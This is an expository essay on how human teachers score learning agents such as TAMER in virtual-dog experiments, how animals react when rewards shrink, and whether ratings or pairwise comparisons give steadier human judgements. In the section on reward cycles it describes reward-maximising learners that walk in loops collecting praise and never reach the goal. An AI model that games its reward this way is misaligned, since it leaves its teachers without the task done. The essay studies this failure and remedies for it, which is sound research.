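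In one experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight "days". They believed they were teaching it, but the dog followed a script in which it improved over the first five days and made no mistakes on the sixth and seventh. Their average reward for a correct step on the way to the house fell by 0.034 a day and was still 0.65 on day 8. In a second experiment, with 41 people, the dog made no mistakes for seven days in a row. The average reward fell by 0.047 a day, from about 0.89 early on to 0.43 on day 12.

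This closely matches the first step of the unlearning argument, because the same teachers gave a smaller reward for the same correct action. A TAMER-style estimate that had settled at 0.89 would fall towards 0.43, and the dog would stop taking the correct step if another action then had a higher estimate. No other action would have a higher estimate if the teacher punished every wrong step. But when Ho and colleagues had 39 people score single steps by different dogs, 16 people's scores formed a cluster in which any step onto the path was rewarded, including backward ones. If a teacher gave a backward step 0.5 early on and the dog did not try it again, the estimate for that step would still be 0.5 when the estimate for the correct step fell below it. This is a projection from the average scores, since the experiment did not train a TAMER learner on them.

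If people scored by advantage, the praise would have fallen to zero, but after seven perfect days teachers still gave 0.43. They had noticed the dog's progress. Their daily ratings of its ability correlated at 0.93 to 0.95 with its true chance of acting correctly. Their ratings of its improvement since the previous day were less accurate, correlating at 0.44 to 0.49 with its true improvement. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the eight-day experiment, put the correlation for improvement at 0.85, so the size of this gap depends on the analysis. If the gap is real, a teacher's standard is more likely to follow how good the learner is than how fast it is improving.

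### Tired teachers or stricter ones

Fatigue could also lead trainers to praise less over time. MacGlashan and colleagues mention it as a rival explanation for the earlier observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. They cite, among other works, *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) for that observation. In that study, students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment, and the researchers recorded how often the students gave feedback.

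A tired teacher should give less feedback whatever the learner does, while a teacher who gives less because the learner is doing well should respond when it does badly. One of the Tetris experiments comes close to testing this difference. Some agents always made the move they rated best. Others made worse moves whenever their trainer's feedback became less frequent. A third group made equally poor moves, but at times determined by another trainer's feedback.

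Across all trainers, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between groups. Knox and colleagues then looked at just the 36 people who had trained a competent player, because a bad move stands out only when the usual moves are good. In this subset, the 10 trainers whose agents responded to silence with bad moves gave more feedback than the 16 whose agents always played their best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). This is slight evidence that fatigue isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't evidence for a rising standard, because a teacher with a fixed standard would also respond to bad moves.

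In the other Tetris experiment, 27 people knew they were teaching and 30 believed they were criticising a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, although some of the researchers had expected the teachers to cut back sharply once the agent played reasonably well. In a Bayesian analysis, no difference between the groups was more than four times as probable as the alternative. So people seem to respond similarly whether or not they think of themselves as teachers. This is relevant to people paid to score language-model answers, but none of these experiments tested such raters. To show that they become stricter as models improve, a study would have to ask them to score the same answers again after seeing better ones.

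How often people give feedback is a poor measure of the risk of unlearning, because a TAMER agent can unlearn when people praise it less strongly, but not when they give no feedback. In the path-following task, people had to respond to each step before continuing, so the falling rewards were scores they actually gave.

The path-following results also give some reason to doubt that fatigue explains the fall in praise. A tired person would presumably leave the slider near its starting point, "do nothing", for good and bad steps alike. On day 12 the script sent the dog up, up and right, as usual, and then back to the start through the garden. The three correct steps earned 0.43 each, or about 1.3 in total, but all six steps together earned only 0.19 on average. The other three steps must therefore have totalled about −1.1, so teachers who had halved their praise were still punishing firmly.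 Day 13, when the dog became erratic again, could have provided a better test, because tired teachers would have kept their praise low while teachers who had lowered their expectations would have praised correct steps more. However, the reported analysis of praise stops at day 12.

### When praise pays for walking in circles

The strange walk on day 12 was also included because it could be a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to where it began with a net gain in reward. Suppose a teacher gives +0.5 for each correct step, −0.5 for each wrong one and +1 for entering the house.

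| Step | Where it takes the dog | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | along the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | along the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right | along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down | into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down | further into the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | out of the garden, to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

A dog that goes straight home earns 2.5 and ends its day. If it has ten steps, it can walk one lap first and earn 3.5. With no limit on steps, it never has to go home. If it discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step, walking laps forever is worth about 17, compared with about 2.5 for going home.

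Unlike unlearning, this failure can happen even when the teacher's standard stays fixed. The learner takes the praised steps more often and keeps collecting reward, but it never finishes the task, because it adds up scores that the teacher meant as separate comments. TAMER avoids this by choosing each step on the next score alone, and from every tile on the path, the step towards the house has the highest next score.

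A moving standard can even help here, because the loop earns less reward as praise fades. The six steps earned an average of +1.20 when people scored single steps by different dogs. In the shorter training experiment, they earned +0.67 on day 8, when 24 of the 37 teachers still gave the loop a positive total. In the longer one, they earned +0.19 on day 12, which was not reliably different from zero.

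In the single-step experiment, 36 of the 39 people made at least one loop profitable. To avoid relying on arbitrary numbers, Ho and colleagues assessed the loops through the garden using each person's own view of whether a dog would accept, say, two scoldings followed by three praises. To check whether people thought of treats as payment and praise as information, they had another 80 people use either a scale with only physical rewards and punishments or one with only words. The results were nearly identical, with 36 of 40 people making profitable loops on the physical scale and 35 of 40 on the verbal one.

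In three further experiments, each with 180 people, teachers trained a learner that responded to their scores. Four of the six learning programs tried to maximise their total reward. The other two treated each score as a sign of whether the action was correct and worked out which behaviour the teacher probably wanted. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each.

People taught both kinds of learner to keep to the path. Only the learners that treated scores as signs consistently went into the house, while the reward-maximisers tended to walk about collecting praise. The reward-maximisers' teachers could see this, but they did not cut praise for intermediate steps more than the other teachers did. In the first of the three experiments, teachers gave slightly more of this praise to learners that planned ahead than to learners that relied on trial and error, even though the planners were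 the best at exploiting it.

The overall pattern was the same when the learners made no random moves and when the cartoon showed a four-year-old boy instead of a dog. The task was also possible, since simulated teachers who gave a large reward for reaching the house and otherwise only punished mistakes succeeded with every type of learner.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops "positive circuits" and trace them to people's tendency to give more reward than punishment. They noticed that nearly all earlier systems trained by human reward had valued future reward unusually little, and they argued that positive circuits justify this, since a learner that doesn't look far ahead has little reason to repeat a loop.

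Their other remedy is to let the task continue after the learner reaches the goal. In the example above, if someone carried the dog back to the start each time it got home, the route home would earn 2.5 every four steps, or about 0.63 per step, against 0.17 for the loop. This change meant that learners that looked far ahead could also succeed. However, Knox and Stone found that people's generosity still caused problems when a learner updated its estimates mainly for situations close to its current one.

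### What teachers mean by a score

A teacher might intend a score as a reward for the learner to maximise, a sign that an action is right or wrong, or a measure of improvement, and each account predicts different scores.

| Account | A detour by a dog that had been bad, alright or good | A correct step by a dog that no longer errs | A learner that circles for praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to maximise | no clear prediction | too small to make a loop profitable | the teacher cuts the praise or punishes more |
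| Sign of correctness | negative in all three cases | positive and constant | the praise continues |
| Measure of improvement | positive, zero, negative | zero | the praise fades as the loop becomes a habit |
| What people did | +9.8, −18.3, −10.8 | fell from about 0.89 to 0.43 | went on praising |

The first account fits the data worst, and each of the other two explains only part of it. If scores signal correctness, we would expect people to punish a familiar detour and still praise a familiar correct step, as they do, but not to score the same detour differently or to praise less over time. If scores measure improvement, those changes make sense, but routine actions should score zero, and they don't. The simplest reading of the data is that people combine the two. Whether the action is right mostly determines whether the score is positive or negative, and the learner's history raises or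 lowers it. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that their correctness model did not fully explain the fading praise, and suggested adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue on theoretical grounds in *Social is special* that learners should not treat a teacher's praise as ordinary reward. They describe a student whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. The mentor stops reading his work after he graduates, but the student keeps writing that way. If he had only wanted praise, he would have stopped. They argue that he took the praise as information about good writing, which still applies after the praise ends.

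Human learners may even take the teacher's reference point into account. Ho and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others in which learners took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one if they believed the teacher knew their ability. Praise for an easy success suggests that the teacher expected little, an inference that TAMER does not make.

A later experiment complicates the idea that people teach best when the learner treats scores as signs. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at one end. Each dog had to learn to walk to the door from every tile. It started on the tile next to the door, so the teacher had to drive it away first and then teach it to walk toward the door.

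| How the dog used scores | Share of dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Ignored future reward, relied mostly on the latest score | 47–51% |
| Did the same, but gave future reward a weight of 0.9 per step | 22–25% |
| Added up all its scores for an action | 30–33% |
| Averaged all its scores for an action | 26–27% |

The last two rows are versions of the sign-reading learner, and people did worse with them than with the short-sighted learner in the first row. The most useful comparison is between the first row and the last. Both learners treated scores as fixed quantities and ignored the future, but the first quickly forgot old scores while the last gave every score equal weight. The forgetful learner was nearly twice as easy to teach, as we would expect if a teacher's old scores go out of date. Chuang and colleagues also shuffled the order of each person's scores for each action, and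 no simulated learner that received the shuffled scores learned the task.

These results show that people change their scores for the same action, but not that their standards rise, because this lesson required them to reverse their feedback. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* recommends that TAMER, too, give recent scores more weight. However, this also makes the learner unlearn an action faster when the teacher only praises it less. At the step size of 0.9 used by the learner that was easiest to teach, a single +1 lowers an estimate from 5 to 1.4.

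## What animals do when a reward shrinks

Since the 1920s, psychologists have been giving animals a generous reward for some behaviour and then cutting it. Rats in these experiments often slow down or drink less even though the behaviour still earns them a reward, which looks a lot like the robot that drove off after mild praise. An important difference is that a trainer's score, unlike a food pellet, may change depending on what the robot did earlier.

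### Three results that can look alike

Suppose one group of rats gets a large reward and then a small one, while a control group gets the small one from the start. Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, distinguishes three things the first group might do after the cut. It may match the controls at once, as if it had never known the large reward. It may decline gradually towards their level, or fail to decline at all. Or it may fall below them, and only this counts as successive negative contrast. Some invented running speeds show the difference:

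| Group | Before the cut | First test after it | A few tests later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, small reward throughout | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shifted, matches at once | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shifted, declines gradually | 20 | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Shifted, shows contrast | 20 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Every shifted group slows down, so a slowdown alone proves only that the animals noticed the change. The controls show how fast rats run for the small reward if they have never had more, so they are needed to tell whether the shifted rats have slowed down more than the smaller reward alone would explain.

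Researchers still leave out the comparison between shifted animals and controls. Casaril and colleagues (2021) reported contrast because mice drank less after a switch to weaker sugar water than before. Daniel points out that they never compared the shifted mice with the controls after the switch, and that in their graphs the mice moved from 12% to 2% sucrose seem to have drunk more than the mice kept on 2%. Testing whether the two groups changed by different amounts doesn't establish contrast either, since all three shifted groups in the table change more than the controls.

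Papini (2014), in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates*, also considers how the animals behave before the reward is cut. If the large-reward and small-reward groups behave alike both before and after the cut, the animals may not have told the two rewards apart, so the absence of contrast is uninformative.

### The early experiments

Tinklepaugh (1928) let rhesus monkeys watch an experimenter hide food under one of two cups. The monkeys loved banana but would also accept lettuce. On some trials the experimenter hid banana and then, behind a screen, swapped it for lettuce. When the screen went up, the monkeys often refused the lettuce and behaved aggressively towards the experimenter. Papini treats this as a special case of contrast, since the monkeys rejected food they would normally have eaten.

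Elliott (1928) trained one group of rats to run a maze for bran mash, which they liked very much, and then switched them to sunflower seeds. Dachowski and Brazier report in *Consummatory incentive contrast* that the switched rats made more errors and ran more slowly than a separate group that had run for seeds from the start.

Crespi (1942) changed the amount of food instead of the kind. His rats ran down a straight runway to a box containing 256 units of food, which he then cut to 16. As Boakes, Badolato and Rehn recount in *Taste aversion learning during successive negative contrast* (2024), running speeds dropped abruptly and then recovered to the level of rats trained on 16 units. The drop could not appear on the first run after the cut, because the rats had to reach the box to discover the smaller reward. Daniel puts the largest difference at about four to six trials after the change.

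Crespi also reported that rats moved up to a large reward ran faster than rats trained on it, which he called an "elation effect". Kenneth Spence objected in 1956 that the rats had not reached their top speed before the increase. A thesis by Wheeler explains that some of the later gain may therefore have come from practice. Crespi could not settle the matter, because he had stopped running his controls when he changed the other rats' rewards and had to extrapolate the controls' later speeds. If anything, this flaw makes the drop in speed after a reward cut more convincing, because further practice would have made the controls faster and widened the gap between them and the rats whose reward was cut.

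Later researchers did obtain positive contrast, the general name for Crespi's elation effect, in some set-ups, such as those with long runways. It remains the less dependable of the two effects. In *Repeated successive contrast in consummatory behavior with repeated shifts in sucrose concentration* (1983), Flaherty, Becker and Checke switched rats between weak and strong sugar water every day. Positive contrast was reliable for the first three increases, then faded as the controls on strong sugar water came to drink more. This is roughly what we would expect from Spence's objection.

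### Five minutes of sugar water a day

Much of the later work measures drinking. In the standard procedure that Daniel describes, rats get five minutes a day with a 32% sucrose solution for ten days, then with a 4% solution for five days. Controls get 4% throughout. The researcher counts licks or times how long each rat spends at the spout. In one experiment that Boakes and colleagues summarise, the rats switched to 4% licked less than half as fast as the controls, though both groups were now drinking the same solution.

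The effect wears off even though the solution stays at 4%. Daniel gives three to five days as typical for rats. In *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats* (2016), the shifted rats drank reliably less than controls on the first two days after the cut but not on the third. Boakes and colleagues describe a slower case, in which time at the spout fell from around 250 seconds to 60 and took about ten sessions to return to the controls' level.

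Rats seem to respond to the proportion by which a reward is cut. Papini and Pellegrini (2006), in *Scaling relative incentive value in consummatory behavior*, compared a cut in a solution's concentration from 32% to 4% with one from 16% to 2%. The first cut is twice as large in percentage points, but both leave one-eighth of the original concentration, and both suppressed drinking to a similar degree. Papini and Pellegrini suggest that this is an instance of Weber's law, under which the smallest change people and animals can detect is proportional to the starting amount. Either 40 minutes or a whole day separated the two solutions, so the old taste could hardly have lingered, and the rats must have been comparing the new solution with a memory of the old one.

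Rats running down a runway for food pellets show the effect too. In *Instrumental successive negative contrast in rats*, Fernández, Puddington and colleagues (2024) found it after a cut from 32 pellets to 4 when rats ran once a day, and after a cut from 16 to 2 when they ran four times per session. Both cuts are again eight to one, but the experiments also differed in training and timing, so they don't isolate the effect of the ratio.

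### Where contrast fails to appear

Running speed usually shows no contrast when the reward is sugar water. Flaherty and Caprio (1976) measured running and licking in the same rats and found strong contrast in the licking and none in the running. The rats adjusted their speed to the weaker solution but didn't overshoot. Papini calls this one of the most puzzling results in the field and notes that nobody has explained it since researchers first noticed it in the 1960s. He suggests, among other possibilities, that rats may have a limited ability to anticipate how sweet a solution will be, which would matter for running because it happens before the rat tastes anything.

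Wheeler reports another exception, which is directly relevant to human teachers. When Gonzalez, Gleitman and Bitterman (1962) reduced a large reward to a small one in small steps, the rats' performance declined gradually and showed no contrast.

Results from other species, which Papini reviews, are mixed:

| Animal | Change in reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opossums, two species | 32% to 4% sucrose | Contrast, which grew over four successive cuts |
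| Babies aged 82 to 112 days | A mobile they moved by kicking went from 10 pieces to 2 | More kicking, and more crying |
| Dogs | Dried liver to dog pellets | Rejected the food more than controls did |
| Starlings | Mealworms to turkey crumbs | Ate less than controls, but probed the old feeder about as often |
| Pigeons | 15 pellets to 1 | Adjusted without contrast |
| Goldfish | Better reward to worse | Adjusted gradually or not at all |

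A smaller reward does not always weaken the rewarded behaviour. When the babies' reward shrank, they kicked harder. Papini mentions similar bursts of activity in rats.

Daniel expected that if mice show contrast the way rats do, a sound version of the standard procedure would reveal it. He gave 64 male mice ten daily sessions with 32%, 16%, 4% or 2% sucrose, then ten sessions with 4% or 2%. The groups differed reliably on only two of the ten days after the change, and on those days the shifted mice drank more than the controls.

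This is good evidence that the standard rat procedure doesn't produce the effect in mice, but weaker evidence that mice lack the effect. Before the cut, the mice drank similar amounts of all four solutions overall. Pilot data had already suggested to Daniel that they didn't much like 32% sucrose. By Papini's check, a mouse that is indifferent between two solutions loses little when one replaces the other. These mice weren't wholly indifferent, though, because they started drinking the stronger solutions sooner. Daniel suggests that contrast might emerge with longer sessions or more of them.

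Others have reported contrast in mice. Clarkson, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions in mice*, measured how many licks a mouse makes in one burst, a common sign of how much it likes a solution. Mice switched from 32% to 4% sucrose made fewer licks per burst than mice that had only had 4%. Daniel objects that the researchers averaged each mouse's results over several sessions, which he thinks makes a false positive more likely. This objection is weaker than he suggests, because averaging repeated measurements of one animal is an ordinary way to reduce noise, provided that the researchers didn't choose the grouping after seeing the results.

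### Explanations for the drop

Abram Amsel's frustration theory is the best-known explanation. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* (2018) summarises the theory as follows. An animal that expects a large reward and gets less enters an unpleasant emotional state, which Amsel called primary frustration. The animal then associates its surroundings with that state, so on later days they can disrupt its behaviour before it has tasted anything. Daniel calls this learned reaction secondary frustration.

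A second explanation is that the animal searches for the lost reward. Searching leaves it less time to drink, and would make sense if the good food had merely moved.

Other psychologists have tried to explain this behavior without emotion or search. E. J. Capaldi and Lynch (1967) argued that the reward is part of the situation in which an animal learns, so changing it puts the animal in less familiar conditions, where the old learning applies less well. In adaptation-level theory, which Bevan applied to rewards, animals judge a reward against a kind of running average of past rewards, so 4% sucrose is far below average after weeks of 32%.

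Repeated cuts help to tell these explanations apart. After many changes, neither reward should be unfamiliar to a rat, so on Capaldi's account the contrast should fade. Adaptation-level theory also predicts less contrast. If a rat gets 32% and 4% solutions on alternate days, its average drifts towards 18%, so the weak solution falls short by 14 points instead of 28. Flaherty and colleagues tested this with 20 rats in four groups. Rats that switched every day showed as much contrast on the ninth cut as on the first, which counts against both accounts, although the groups were small.

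The result holds for drinking, but some runway studies contradict it. Capaldi and Lynch found that contrast did not recur when the reward was cut a second time, and Goomas (1981) found it on the first two cuts but not on the next four. According to Papini, damage to the hippocampus also affects contrast in running but not in drinking. The two kinds of contrast may therefore have different causes and need separate explanations.

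Anti-anxiety drugs such as diazepam reduce contrast in drinking, as frustration theory would predict. There is also evidence for the search explanation. The starlings that had lost their mealworms switched between feeders more than controls did, and Flaherty and colleagues found that shifted rats in a large open box crossed more squares and reared up against the walls more often. The researchers saw this activity as consistent with an emotional reaction, and an agitated rat may well look the same as a searching one. Strong contrast also occurs in cages about 25 cm long, where there is little to search, so search is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Frustration may cause the search. Papini suggests that it weakens an animal's attachment to a place that used to be rewarding and pushes the animal to look elsewhere.

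The experiment with gradual cuts does not test any of these accounts, because its result is consistent with all of them. Small steps are less surprising, give animals no strong reason to search, change the conditions only slightly and let a running average keep up.

### Whether the animal has lost anything

Crespi's rats ran down the runway, found food and then ran more slowly. In the narrow sense used for the robot, they unlearned. But a rat can remember the route and the food at the end of it, and still run slowly because it no longer expects much food or because it is upset. This is why psychologists distinguish learning from performance.

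Drinking that has dropped to a quarter of its old level returns to normal within days on the same solution that caused the drop. This recovery suggests that the cut changed the rat's performance rather than erasing what it had learned. If the cut had erased that learning, the rat would have to relearn it, and would do so no faster on the small reward than the controls learned.

Restoring the large reward gives a second line of evidence. In *Reward magnitude shifts* (1966), rats with a history of large rewards sped up faster than others when large rewards came back, so they had kept something from the first stage through the period of small rewards. The rats that Flaherty and colleagues returned to 32% sucrose also resumed drinking more than the controls.

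Still, the animals do learn something from the cut. Secondary frustration is one learned reaction, and Boakes and colleagues looked for another, a dislike of the new taste. They gave rats 10% sucrose for 12 sessions and then switched them to saccharin, adding vanilla only in the first saccharin session. In a later choice between vanilla-flavoured and plain water, these rats took 45.5% of their fluid from the vanilla bottle, against 58.2% for rats that had been drinking saccharin all along. The difference was barely significant and disappeared when the researchers averaged the results with those of a second test. Salt and quinine produced clearer aversions in two further experiments.

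Switching rats from sucrose to saccharin also had an unusually long effect. They were still drinking less saccharin than controls in the last four of the 12 sessions, though the gap had narrowed. Boakes and colleagues do not think a lasting dislike explains this, because in a parallel study the rats' measured liking for saccharin recovered well before their intake did. So recovery can be slow, especially when the reward changes in kind, and a slow recovery does not prove that the animal values the reward less.

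### People who learn values relative to the alternatives

The reference point for a reward can be another reward on offer at the same time, as well as a past one. Webber, Mankin and Cromwell (2016), in *Striatal Activity and Reward Relativity*, trained ten rats to work for one, two or four sugar pellets, with a tone signalling how many were coming. They recorded from single neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps process rewards. Some neurons responded differently to the same number of pellets depending on whether the session offered only that amount or mixed it with another. The difference was often a contrast effect, but some neurons showed the opposite, as if some of one reward's value had spread to the other.

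Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, proposed that people compare each outcome with what the situation usually brings before they store its value. Experiments on people show that storing values this way can cause problems, but it helps when the usual result is a loss. Losing nothing then counts as a success and reinforces the choice that led to it.

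Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) tested the downside in *Two sides of the same coin*. People learned by trial and error to choose between symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better symbol in each pair gave the prize 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The researchers then recombined the symbols, so people sometimes had to choose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair and the better symbol from a 1-point pair.

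| Symbol | Average payment | Average as a share of the prize in its original pair |
|---|---|---|
| Worse one from a 10-point pair | 2.5 points | 0.25 |
| Better one from a 1-point pair | 0.75 points | 0.75 |

People tended to choose the second symbol, even though the first is worth more than three times as much. They had learned which symbol was better within each pair and then used that knowledge to compare symbols from different pairs, though it wasn't enough to determine which was worth more. They made this error more often when the first stage was easier, so poor learning doesn't explain it.

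### How far the rat resembles the robot

In the animal experiments, a 4% solution contains the same amount of sugar whichever rat drinks it, but a rat's reaction to it depends on the rat's history. In TAMER, by contrast, the trainer's score depends on the robot's history, and the program treats that score as fixed. So negative contrast in rats is not evidence that teachers raise their standards, nor is it evidence of what happens to a learner that treats scores as absolute.

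TAMER could not even reproduce contrast in its estimates. After a cut from 5 to 1, an estimate falls towards 1 from above and never goes below it. This is Daniel's gradual decline, the pattern of the goldfish. The robot nevertheless left its post, and the unshifted control group from the animal laboratory helps to explain why. Using the same illustrative numbers as before, with a step size of 0.6, imagine a second robot whose trainer had been sparing with praise from the beginning, so that all its estimates were a fifth as large:

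| Robot's history | Estimates before the test | Estimates after one +1 for staying | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous scores, then a mild one | staying 5, moving 3 | staying 2.6, moving 3 | moves |
| Mild scores throughout | staying 1, moving 0.6 | staying 1, moving 0.6 | stays |

The generously trained robot behaves worse than the control, as a rat does in negative contrast, but its estimate for staying is still more than twice the control's. It leaves because its estimate for moving still dates from the generous period. A rat can show contrast even without an alternative, by drinking less from the only spout in the cage.

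The rat and the robot also recover differently. The rat returns to normal with nothing more than the small reward. More mild praise would only move the robot's estimate for staying closer to 1, and staying would not have the higher estimate again until something lowered the estimate for moving.

Results from rats would mislead a designer most when rewards shrink gradually. The teachers whom Ho and colleagues studied reduced their praise by only a few hundredths of a point a day, and cuts that gradual are the kind that produced no contrast in rats. In TAMER, however, small drops add up until another action has a higher estimate. TAMER's choice also doesn't depend on the proportional size of a cut in the way a rat's response does. If the scores for staying had been 14 and then 10, with moving at 12, the estimate for staying would have dropped to 11.6 and the robot would have driven off, though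 a rat might hardly notice a cut of less than a third.

A learner that subtracts a baseline from each reward is a closer machine counterpart to the rat. It compares each reward with earlier ones, so it treats a small reward after large ones as a penalty, much as adaptation-level theory says a rat treats weak sugar water after strong. Rats are therefore a reason not to assume that interpreting rewards relatively is always the safe choice, since a receiver that compares rewards can weaken a behaviour even when the giver's standard stays the same. Here too, the likeness does not extend to recovery. Once the learner's baseline has fallen to the smaller reward, further rewards of that size change nothing, and the weakened behaviour does not recover unless the learner happens to try something else.

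The experiments with recombined symbols resemble the robot's failure more than the rat experiments do, even though their rewards were fixed too. People learned about symbols in separate pairs, and the robot learned about the ball and the cylinder in separate lessons. Both went wrong when they compared options from different lessons, because the values they had stored did not share a reference point. The mismatch came from the way people stored rewards in the symbol experiments and from the trainer's scores in the robot's case. A test that repeated the training choices would have missed the problem, because the stored values were good enough for those choices.

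## Do people judge more steadily by rating or by comparing?

Collected human judgements can turn out not to be comparable with each other, as happened with people in the symbol experiments, and the choice between rating and comparing affects that risk. A judgement is steady if it stays the same when someone else makes it, when the same person repeats it, and when the item appears among different items. Ratings and comparisons both fall short of this, usually in different ways.

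### What moves a rating

People can mean different things by the same number. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, using calibration questions that have the same objective answer for everyone. The roughly 3,350 Mechanical Turk workers in the sample used the scale in substantially different ways, and the differences were partly related to demographics.

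Ratings also bunch near the top when everything on the list is desirable. A 1980 survey asked American parents to rate 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the survey's test of question formats, parents on average rated all 13 as important. When most answers are 4s and 5s, a careless error of one point can change how the qualities rank.

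Even without bias, one person's rating is a weak measurement. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people score written or spoken answers from language models, using a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number. For written answers, only about 24% of the variation in single scores reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between people and from noise. If r is that share for one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

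kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.24, four raters reach about 0.56 and nine reach 0.74.

The other items in a set can move a rating too. Allen Parducci, an American psychologist, described how in his range-frequency theory of the 1960s. People place an item partly by where it lies between the worst and best items in the set, and partly by how many of the others it beats. Suppose the two count equally and a judge rates answers from 1 to 7. An answer of quality 50, on an invented scale, then gets these ratings:

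| Other answers in the set | Position between worst and best | Share of the others it beats | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 20, 55, 58, 60 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 40, 60, 70, 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

As a learner improves, its teacher moves from the first row to the last. The teacher's rating for the same answer drops from 5.5 to 2.5, even though the teacher never decided to be stricter. This may be one reason praise faded in the virtual-dog experiments. Once most of a dog's steps are correct, a correct step beats fewer of the others.

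Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in people's ratings over 20 trials, which suggests that tiredness did not shift the ratings. But they showed the answers in random order, so the mix of good and bad answers stayed roughly constant, and range-frequency theory predicts drift only when that mix changes.

An extreme case comes from moral psychology, where *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) found across nine experiments that people could rate a humiliating prank as being as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or even worse. Chituc (2025), describing the work, explained that participants rated the war crime as worse only when they saw both acts. Those who saw only one presumably judged the prank against other pranks and the murder against other war crimes, much as, in Chituc's analogy, people call a dog big and a house small even though the house is larger.

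### Whether any judgement is absolute

Some psychologists think ratings behave this way because people can judge magnitude only by comparison. Donald Laming argued from experiments on the senses that every judgement compares one thing with another, and that even these comparisons yield little more than an order. Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater built a mathematical model on a similar idea in 2005. In the task they modelled, people hear, say, ten tones of different loudness, one at a time, and number each from 1 to 10. People start to make mistakes once there are more than about seven tones, and making the differences in loudness larger helps surprisingly little. In the model, people have no lasting memory of how loud a "6" is. They estimate how much louder or quieter the new tone is than the previous one, and use that to adjust the previous tone's number, which the experimenter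 has just told them.

The claim has exceptions, such as people with perfect pitch, who can name a note without hearing another first. But if it holds for most judgements, people may rate each item against a different reference point.

The standard reply is to give people a fixed benchmark. In magnitude estimation, the experimenter assigns a number to one act and asks people to score other acts in proportion to it. With a benchmark, the nonsensical results about the prank disappeared, even when each person judged only one of the two acts. The same change of method nearly reversed the conclusion of a recent study of moral luck, the tendency to blame people for outcomes they didn't control. These results show that relative judgements can produce a common scale if everyone has the same reference, but they don't refute Laming, because people are still comparing.

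Labels help to the extent that they are concrete. "Very important" has the same weakness as "big", because each person decides what it means, whereas "sits within three seconds" leaves little to decide. Where concrete labels are impossible, calibration items can do some of the work. Prati, who reviewed the calibration study, praised its use of a "shifter" and a "stretcher", two corrections for where people centre their answers and how widely they spread them. Suppose two calibration items have agreed values of 2 and 8:

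| Judge | Scores for the two calibration items | How the judge uses the scale | Score for a new item | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 and 7 | 3 + 0.5 × value | 6 | (6 − 3) / 0.5 = 6 |
| Bold | 1 and 10 | −2 + 1.5 × value | 7 | (7 + 2) / 1.5 = 6 |

The two judges' scores differ on the form but agree after the correction. Repeating a calibration item each week also shows whether a judge's standard has moved. For a dog trainer, the item could be a recording of one slow sit. If its score falls from 8 to 3, the trainer's standard has changed, and the program can adjust the other scores before it learns from them. The method assumes that people stretch the scale by the same amount throughout its range. It also assumes that they treat calibration items like any others, but someone who recognises the recording may repeat last week's score.

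### What a choice between two items removes

Choosing between two items cancels many of these errors without the need to measure them. If a judge's impression of an item is a + b × quality, with b above zero, the better item makes the stronger impression whatever a and b are, so a harsh judge and a lenient one make the same choices. If a judge's standard rises between Monday and Friday, the choices don't change as long as the judge sees both items in each pair on the same day.

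Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, published in 1927, adds noise to this picture. Each time someone considers an item, the strength of the impression varies around an average according to a bell curve, and the person picks whichever item made the stronger impression at that moment. If the average impressions are wᵢ and wⱼ, then

P(i preferred to j) = Φ((wᵢ − wⱼ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and σ is the noise in the difference. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form with a slightly different curve. Thurstone used his method the same year to scale the seriousness of crimes. In a later study of 20 moral violations, *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude*, response times showed what psychologists call a distance effect, meaning that people decide faster when two items are further apart. That fits Thurstone's idea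 of noisy impressions on a single scale.

The noise σ depends on how the two impressions vary together:

σ² = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ

Here σᵢ and σⱼ measure how much each impression varies, and r is the correlation between them. If both equal 1 and the impressions are independent, σ is 1.41, and people pick an item that is better by 1 about 76% of the time. If mood, attention and current standards affect both impressions, so that r is 0.8, σ drops to 0.63 and they pick it about 94% of the time. Seeing two items together helps because much of the error is common to both. The most widely used version of the law, Case V, assumes that all impressions vary equally and independently. Its formula therefore has no term for this advantage, which appears only as a smaller estimate of σ.

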